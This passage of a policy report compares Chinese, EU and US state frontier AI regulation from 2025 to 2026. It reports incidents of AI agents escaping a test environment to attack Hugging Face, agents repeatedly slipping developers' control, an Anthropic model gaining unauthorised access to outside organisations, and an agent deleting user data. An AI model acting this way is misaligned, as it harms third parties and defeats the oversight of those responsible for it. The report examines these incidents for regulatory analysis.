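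To speed up adoption, the State Council wants better models and chips, shared datasets, cheaper computing power, and national pilot bases where companies can try out uses of AI. It also wants to support the industry through government funding and procurement, and it asks for more tolerance of failed trials. It says universities should consider giving students credit for contributing to open-source projects. In 2026 the government added AI devices to its subsidies for consumer goods, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*.

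The last of the 14 numbered items covers safety. In it, the State Council asks for work to reduce the risks of opaque models, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and algorithmic bias, and repeats Xi's April request for monitoring and emergency-response systems. In the 13th item, it asks for new laws and improvements to the existing system of security assessments and filings. Neither item includes a numerical target or a deadline, and neither mentions weapons or loss of control.

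### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 AI Plus became part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a separate box on AI Plus lists the same six areas. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) says the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while this one treats it mostly as something to put to productive use.

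The planners also wrote of "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", which Trivium China calls the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The reference is cautious and gives no date or preferred method. Concordia AI notes that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the same connotations as "AGI" in English.

The plan has more on safety than its predecessor. It calls for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, and for stronger algorithm registration and security assessment. But the only specific dangers in that passage are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The planners mentioned jobs more often, and asked officials to monitor AI's effects on employment and help workers retrain.

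The plan's main table lists 20 national indicators, and none measures AI adoption or AI safety. Eight are binding, including those for forest cover, air quality and years of schooling. The binding figures under the heading of security are for grain and energy production. The 70 and 90 per cent adoption targets therefore rank below the government's firmest commitments.

Commentators disagreed about the plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found it "remarkably subdued" given the success of Chinese developers. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) saw a bid for technological dominance in the rivalry with the United States. The text partly supports both readings, since the planners were reserved about general AI but wanted to "seize strategic advantages" in industrial uses of AI.

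### Who promotes AI and who controls it

The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, in charge of coordinating AI Plus. Other bodies write the detailed plans. The NDRC and the energy regulator issued one for energy, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025). In September 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published another for software companies, with goals for 2028, as People's Daily's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reported.

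Local governments have also set their own targets. Chongqing, a very large municipality in the south-west, aimed in its December 2025 AI Plus action plan for an adoption rate above 70 per cent by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and above 80 per cent by 2027. Its AI development plan for 2026 to 2030 raises the target to more than 90 per cent by 2030. That plan also includes the goal of a "basically sound" system of safety governance by 2030, but sets no numerical target for it.

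The State Council did not specify how it would reward officials who meet the targets, so the evidence about their incentives is indirect. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an article by Arcesati for the German think tank MERICS, describes the percentage targets as aspirations that tell officials and companies where to direct their efforts. Chongqing's decision to move faster than the national timetable fits that description. Arcesati adds that local governments short of money are also joining the campaign, which suggests that officials see some advantage in it.

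The CAC and the Ministry of State Security are mainly responsible for control. Their officials have less reason to welcome fast adoption, because they have failed at their job if a chatbot spreads forbidden content or leaks secrets.

The division is far from complete. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, sets out plans to select 1,000 model companies and improve safety governance. The CAC issued it with seven other bodies, including the NDRC and the industry ministry. On the growth side, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, told reporters in March 2026 that AI must "remain under the control of people". In its annual report that month, the NDRC called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks.

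The security minister, Chen Yixin, also supports adoption. In the September 2026 essay on AI risks, Chen called for an "application-oriented approach" in which innovation is the main driving force and security the baseline (translated by David Cowhig in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). Security officials have their own reasons to want AI, since the governance part of AI Plus includes tools for policing and for identifying information online. Agencies on both sides therefore accept that China should adopt AI quickly, and any disagreement is about the conditions.

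### Progress towards the targets

Officials gave adoption figures in late 2026 that are hard to reconcile. The NDRC said AI's overall penetration rate in key industries had passed 80 per cent and the country had more than 30 pilot bases, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 per cent.

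Both figures could be right. If the NDRC counts an industry as using AI once some of its companies do, its rate will be far higher than the share of individual companies using AI. Neither figure measures the use of smart terminals and agents, which the State Council's targets cover. The same official said that companies had shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026, which shows rapid sales but not what share of devices in use have AI. Cowhig reports that more than 500 million people in China, a little over a third of the population, had used AI applications by mid-2026.

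These numbers are all official or second-hand, and officials promoting adoption have reason to choose flattering ones. They support the conclusion that AI is spreading fast in China, but they cannot show whether the country will meet its 2027 target. Arcesati would prefer to measure success by output per worker, because a factory can install robots without becoming more productive.

### Does putting adoption first refute the reversal claim?

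The case against the reversal claim starts from the idea that governments set numbers and deadlines for what they most want officials to achieve. Beijing set them for AI adoption but not for AI safety. On this view, Beijing has not put safety first, so it cannot have taken over the West's former role of doing so. TC260 later gave this argument some support when it wrote in Framework 3.0 that promoting innovation was the first task.

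The State Council could have set a safety target that was at least as easy to check as the undefined penetration rate. For example, it could have required that by 2027 developers test every leading model for its ability to help with weapons before releasing it. The lack of a safety target therefore can't be explained by safety being impossible to measure.

But the argument relies too much on numerical targets. If Arcesati is right that the percentages are aspirations, they show what Beijing wants but not how much safety it would give up to get it. The West would also have failed the test in 2023, because the countries at Bletchley set no numerical targets for safety and they too asked for "pro-innovation" regulation.

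Washington also promotes adoption, including in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. China could put adoption ahead of safety and still do more about safety than the United States, so its priorities do not settle the strong form of the claim. However, this argument gives little support for a reversal, because it fits Just Security's finding that the two governments had similar policies.

#### Using AI and building stronger AI

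A better defence of China's record is that using existing models widely is different from racing to build more dangerous ones. In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They take AI very seriously as a technology for factories, hospitals and schools, while American laboratories compete to reach AGI first. If the gravest dangers come from the most capable models, a country that concentrates on applications adds less to them, because using a model in more factories does not make it better at designing a pathogen.

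This defence has some merit, but it does not show that Chinese leaders are being cautious. Chan also says that American export controls on chips limit Chinese laboratories' computing power and slow their training of large models. Some of China's restraint may therefore be involuntary. Leaders who doubt that AGI is near also have little reason to race towards it, whatever they think of its dangers.

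Adoption and the development of stronger AI are also not fully separate. In the five-year plan, "high-value application scenarios" are supposed to drive improvements in models, so the planners expect wide use to produce stronger AI. The State Council also wants breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and promotes open-source models. TC260 warned about the dangers of open-source models three weeks later.

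#### Security as a condition of development

Chinese officials would probably reject the idea that they must put either adoption or safety first. The five-year plan lists "ensuring both development and security" among its core principles, and Chen's word "baseline" suggests a minimum that adoption must not breach. Ding Xuexiang expressed the same view when he compared safety to a car's brakes. A government that thinks this way doesn't need a safety target to match its adoption target, just as a city can plan to build 10,000 homes and require all of them to meet the fire code.

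A push for adoption is compatible with safety only if the rules cover the danger in question and someone can halt deployment. China meets both conditions for content security, because the CAC can refuse a company's filing. AI Plus meets neither condition for frontier risk, because the State Council named hallucinations and bias but no catastrophic harms, and gave no agency the power to pause adoption if such a danger appeared. Any such power would have to come from other Chinese rules.

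#### Risks from wide use

Some dangers also grow as AI is used more widely, even if the models get no stronger. An agent with access to bank accounts, company networks or industrial equipment can do damage that a chatbot cannot. If thousands of organisations rely on the same model, one flaw can affect them all. R. David Edelman, who appeared with Chan on the Brookings podcast, pointed out that criminals can produce convincing scams much faster with models that are merely "pretty good" at writing documents.

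Some Chinese delegates raised this problem when the legislature and its advisory body met in March 2026. Concordia AI reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, warned of "hacker agents". Qi Xiangdong, who chairs another security company, Qi-Anxin, said that AI systems with superhuman abilities and wide permissions could escape human control. Both men sell cybersecurity and recommended using AI for defence, so they had a commercial interest in these warnings. Still, they were warning about products that the premier was promoting at the same meetings. In his work report, he called for faster use of agents, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). He also mentioned "improving AI governance", which no earlier work report had done.

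TC260's Framework 2.0 supports the delegates' concern because it grades systems by their uses and reach as well as their intelligence. AI Plus is meant to extend that reach everywhere, and it moves AI into sensitive uses in hospitals, government offices and power systems. The NDRC's priorities for the next few years include mining, work at heights and emergency response. AI could save lives by replacing people in these dangerous jobs, but its mistakes could also kill people. By TC260's criteria, AI Plus will increase risk even if Chinese models never become more capable. Regulators have since begun to write rules for agents.

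## Frontier safety law in the EU and the US states, 2025 to 2026

The EU's AI Act set a deadline for frontier safety, unlike China's AI Plus policy. From 2 August 2025, ten days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, the Act required developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks. California adopted a frontier safety law that September, and New York and Illinois followed. By December 2026 the West had more binding law on frontier safety than when Biden left office, although none of the new US law was federal.

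### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The European Commission can add models below the line, and a developer can argue that its own model should not count. Small companies and developers of open-weight models have no exemption from these duties, which are to:

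- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. American officials had left loss of control out of CAISI's instructions a month earlier. Companies that sign the chapter promise to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test each model against that level, and send the AI Office a report before release. They must normally also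 bring in outside evaluators. Many of the same companies had promised at Seoul to set thresholds, but not to show a regulator the results.

The chapter also gives a company two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty. Signing is voluntary, but Meta is still bound by the duties the code covers and has to satisfy the AI Office in some other way. No leading Chinese developer was among the original signatories, although Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the Seoul commitments.

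### What Brussels dropped and what it delayed

The EU did retreat in other areas. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and made it easier for claimants to prove that a company's fault had led to the damage. On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive dealt with compensation, but the risk of being sued also gives companies a reason to be careful. A revised EU law on defective products fills part of the gap. It covers software, including AI, and applies from 9 December 2026.

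The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, changed the AI Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the new dates. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028. Companies whose systems were already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to put machine-readable marks on AI-made content. The amendments also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

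The Omnibus did not delay the frontier duties, which had applied since August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026, as the Act had originally provided. The Omnibus can reasonably be called a retreat on harms such as biased hiring software, but it is poor evidence that Europe gave up on frontier safety.

### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

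Weeks earlier, in July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

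The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. More than 30 companies received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions concerned the safety of advanced models, and others concerned copyright and training data.

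On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations over the summer. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

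Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that its duties apply to companies that place models on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agents were running on unreleased experimental models. If the Act does not apply to such models, it does not cover the period when a developer knows least about what a new model can do.

Staffing is another constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), far fewer than Britain's AI Security Institute employs. The steps reported by early December were requests and warnings, not fines or recalls. It is too early to call this weak enforcement, since regulators usually have to gather evidence before imposing penalties.

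### Three American state laws

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The causes it recognises include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and, in the words of a California State Assembly analysis, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

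Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks, and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on it. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. This requirement partly replaces the reporting to the Commerce Department that Trump cancelled in January 2025. It also covers models that the public cannot use, which China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not.

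New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the final version, without the ban, on 27 March 2026. It gives New York's financial regulator broad authority to write further rules, so the state may be able to add requirements without new legislation.

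Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law also follows California's model, but adds yearly audits by independent outside auditors. They must be competent and free of conflicts of interest, and their results will be published in some form, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's whistleblower rules are also the strictest of the three. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them every month on what the company has done.

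| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model; audit results |
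| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that "certain obligations" in Illinois, including the audits, begin in 2028. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the safety framework requirement also begins then. This timing will make little difference to most large developers, because California already requires a framework.

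The state penalties are far smaller than the EU's. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of sales.

### Washington against the states

Republicans in Congress tried to block state frontier safety laws before any state had enacted one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision.

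On 11 December 2025, Trump then signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states on grounds such as unconstitutional interference with interstate trade. Trump also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money.

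An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court to do so. The order also did not deter legislators from passing frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and the final version three months later, and Illinois acted after that. As late as November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advised California on how to implement SB 53.

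Only Congress can replace all three laws at once. In March 2026 the White House sent it a framework for AI legislation, part of what Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes as a strategy of reducing fragmentation through pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Several proposals followed:

- **The Great American AI Act.** Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released this draft in June. It would set federal rules for frontier developers and override state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that it could override all three state frontier laws.
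- **The FRONTIER Act.** Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced this narrower bill on frontier models on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September.
- **A Senate bill.** Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a text in September that would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. They had not published it, and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

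None of these had become law by early December.

Pre-emption can weaken or strengthen frontier safety, depending on what Congress replaces the state laws with. The House bill of 2025 would have replaced them with nothing. The Senate proposal would let the federal government block releases, a power no state has. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so much state law. By the summer of 2026, the federal debate had moved a long way from Vance's speech in Paris, and members of both parties were arguing about which frontier rules to have.

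### Releasing a model in December 2026

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue releases a new model in Europe and the United States on 15 December 2026. It trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations, 20 times the EU threshold and twice California's.

The company's European duties began long before the release. It had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass 10^25 operations, and it probably learned this during training or earlier. By 15 December it must have evaluated the model, tested it adversarially, reduced the systemic risks it found and secured the model against theft. Like every developer of general-purpose models, it must also have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. If it signed the code's Safety and Security chapter, it must send the AI Office a report explaining why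 it considers the remaining risk acceptable; otherwise, it must be ready to show that its own methods are adequate.

California's requirements are lighter and more public. By the day of release, the company must publish a report on its website covering the model's intended uses and limits, a summary of the company's catastrophic risk assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. The company must not make false or misleading statements about these risks. After release, it must report any critical safety incident within 15 days and continue sending summaries on internal use.

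The New York and Illinois laws do not apply until 1 January 2027. From that date the company has 72 hours to report a serious incident involving the model in either state. None of these laws requires the company to get permission before releasing the model, though the Commission could later restrict it.

If the company used more efficient methods to reach the same abilities with 5 × 10^25 operations, the European duties would not change, but SB 53 would not apply to the model. SB 53 therefore has the same weakness that Newsom criticised when he vetoed SB 1047.

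### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics object that the American laws mostly require companies to describe what they do. An analysis for the California State Assembly acknowledged that an earlier draft of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans. A developer could publish an undemanding plan, follow it and stay within the law. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

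The Hugging Face attack gave the critics a strong example. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) shows that most of the incidents developers must report under SB 53 involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. Developers must also report a model deceiving them to evade their controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), SB 53 did not require a report even though hundreds of agents had attacked another company for days. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI later admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He obtained that figure through an investigation, not through SB 53's reporting system.

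Defenders of the laws reply that disclosure turns a voluntary safety policy into an enforceable one. A company that broke its Seoul commitments risked little more than embarrassment. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments for its models, including on loss of control, and might have broken SB 53 by not doing so for its latest releases.

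This reply is a sound reading of the law, but nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, the heading of his complaint cited California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Part of his argument still matches the defenders', because he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. An unfair-competition claim can also rest on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 may still be relevant to the suit. The suit shows that California could act without a special frontier law, which weakens the argument for SB 53. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than "publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. A law that required developers to report such incidents would have made him less dependent on the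 company's cooperation.

Enforceable promises also give developers a reason to promise less. A California developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Journalists and rivals would notice, which may restrain a company that wants customers to trust it, but the law does not set a minimum standard. Auditors in Illinois will check whether developers comply with the law, not whether their frameworks are strict enough. The audits should at least make it harder for a company to claim that it follows a policy it has quietly dropped.

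The objection is much weaker against the EU's rules. They require developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can order developers to do more. The EU's weaknesses are its small staff and the uncertainty over unreleased models.

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had an interest in appearing responsible then, and stricter rules would also bind its competitors. Even so, its request makes it harder to argue that the existing law is too strict.

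## What Chinese regulators and developers do about frontier risk

China requires companies to pass an official review before offering a chatbot to the public, a requirement that neither the EU nor the American states have adopted. The review tests mainly for forbidden, discriminatory or unlawful content. If it tested for loss of control, or for help with weapons or large cyberattacks, the strong form of the reversal claim would be close to true. Chinese developers have also published much less about frontier risk than the leading American ones, although a few took more visible precautions in 2026.

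### How a chatbot gets approved

The technical detail behind the filing that the 2023 Interim Measures require is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the police ministry. A developer that follows the standard goes through these steps:

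1. It samples every source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
2. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and updates the bank at least once a month.
3. It writes at least 500 more questions that the model must refuse to answer, and another 500 that it must not refuse.
4. It tests the model. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.
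5. It files the results with the CAC, monitors the service after launch, and assesses it again after important updates.

The list of risks begins with eight violations of "core socialist values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine kinds of discrimination follow, then five commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets, and seven violations of personal rights, such as defamation. The last two risks are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Developers need at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups but only 20 for each of the others. They can't pass by making a model avoid politics altogether, because it must answer some questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

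The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with weapons or cyberattacks. A tester could put a question about nerve gas under terrorism, or under a catch-all item for content that other laws prohibit, but the question would still test content rather than measure real help with a weapon. The pass mark is also too low for such dangers. One failure in ten is unpleasant when the service insults a user, but could cause a catastrophe if it gives an attacker a working recipe for a pathogen.

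Besides chemical and biological weapons, TC260 dropped self-replication and malware from the standard's final list of dangers. The February 2024 text on which the drafters based the standard had named both, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

The standard is officially "recommended", so it isn't legally enforceable on its own. But regulators use such standards to judge whether companies have met their legal duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. A company that wants the CAC to accept its filing therefore has little choice but to follow the standard.

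### What the newer rules add

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-made text, images, audio and video with both a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden mark. The labels help people recognise deepfakes and fraud, but they don't limit what a model can do.

In October 2025, China passed an amendment adding AI governance to its Cybersecurity Law, a national statute. Under Article 20, the state is to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation", as translated in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents. Article 20 gives regulators a legal basis for future rules but places no specific duty on developers.

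Rules on ethics review, in force since March 2026, come closer to frontier risk because they cover research as well as public services. Universities, institutes and companies that develop AI must set up ethics committees. Outside experts must also review three kinds of project:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models that can mobilise public opinion;
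- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk.

The last of these could cover some ways of losing control of AI, such as a system running a chemical plant badly. But whether a project needs this review depends on where people plan to use the system, so a general-purpose model still in the laboratory might not need it. The reviewers' criteria, as Legal 500 describes them, include fairness, transparency and resistance to attack, but not whether a model could help make a weapon.

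Binding rules on companion AI followed in July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Providers must not encourage self-harm, foster dependency or manipulate users into decisions that hurt them, and they must not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. If a user is in extreme distress, the provider must step in and, if necessary, call an emergency contact. A provider must also submit a safety assessment after a major technical change, or once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These protections are substantial, and they address harms that chatbots have already caused.

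#### The opinions on agents

In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and the industry ministry issued opinions on AI agents that sound more like frontier safety. In Sinocism's translation, the three bodies call the safety and reliability of agents "bottom-line requirements" and want tools that can detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions. They also separate decisions that only the user may make from those that need the user's permission and those the agent may make alone, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed "behavioral loss-of-control" as a risk of agents, along with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions.

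However, the opinions are a policy document and create no enforceable duties for developers. According to Legal 500, China still has no dedicated rules for agents, although existing rules on generative AI and recommendation algorithms cover some of what they do. The three bodies support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but these will bind companies only once regulators have written them. The same CAC official described the opinions as a way of carrying out AI Plus, including its 70 per cent adoption target. The official seems to have understood loss of control as an agent exceeding its user's instructions, which is a milder problem than a system that nobody can stop.

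Early in 2026, Chinese authorities showed that they could act on agents without waiting for a law. After an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments, regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. The national computer emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or essential business data. An industry alliance told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut it down at once. Zhang and colleagues describe the episode as a small but real case of AI acting against its user's wishes. The government's ability to restrict a product in state offices this quickly would be useful in an emergency, though its stated reason here was data security.

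Enforcement has followed the same priorities as the rules. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against companies that had failed to file their services, label content or manage their training data properly, and against those spreading false information. No rule described here requires a developer to test whether a model could help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. Zhang and colleagues recommend making such tests a condition of approval, which suggests that regulators do not already require them.

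### What developers promised and published

Zhipu (now Z.ai) promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. By December 2025, ten months after Paris, neither Zhipu nor the other two Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published one. Zhang and colleagues take this from a count by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Five of the 17 other signatories had not published one either. Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

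The Chinese industry pledge, even in its 2025 version, has given outsiders little to check. Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek's unpublished tests reportedly cover self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Private tests can still lead a company to fix a model, but a foreign government or a hospital choosing software can't use them to check whether it did.

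A larger count by SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, gave a similar result. It covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 (3.6 per cent) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are, because it gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship and includes years when few developers anywhere published such tests. A fair comparison would need the same count for Western companies. Even so, nine models with results at launch is very few for nine companies over nearly six years.

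Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, a model with strong cybersecurity skills that it announced in August 2026. It delayed the public release for about two weeks for more security checks, and at first limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted a view that Chinese companies were becoming "more sophisticated" at managing the risks of open-weight models. They also reported critics' objection that such protections are hard to enforce once people can download and alter the model. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, records that Z.ai did then publish the weights, so the delay was a real precaution but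 protected the public only briefly.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 framework, written with Concordia AI, is the most developed Chinese method for handling frontier risk. It sets two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line and a red line. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protections and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a red line can lead the developer to restrict further development or withhold the model. One red line for biology is making it easier for people to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. To measure how close a model is, the laboratory proposes using existing sets of questions on hazardous knowledge and practical laboratory work. It also recommends that developers predict a model's abilities before training it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

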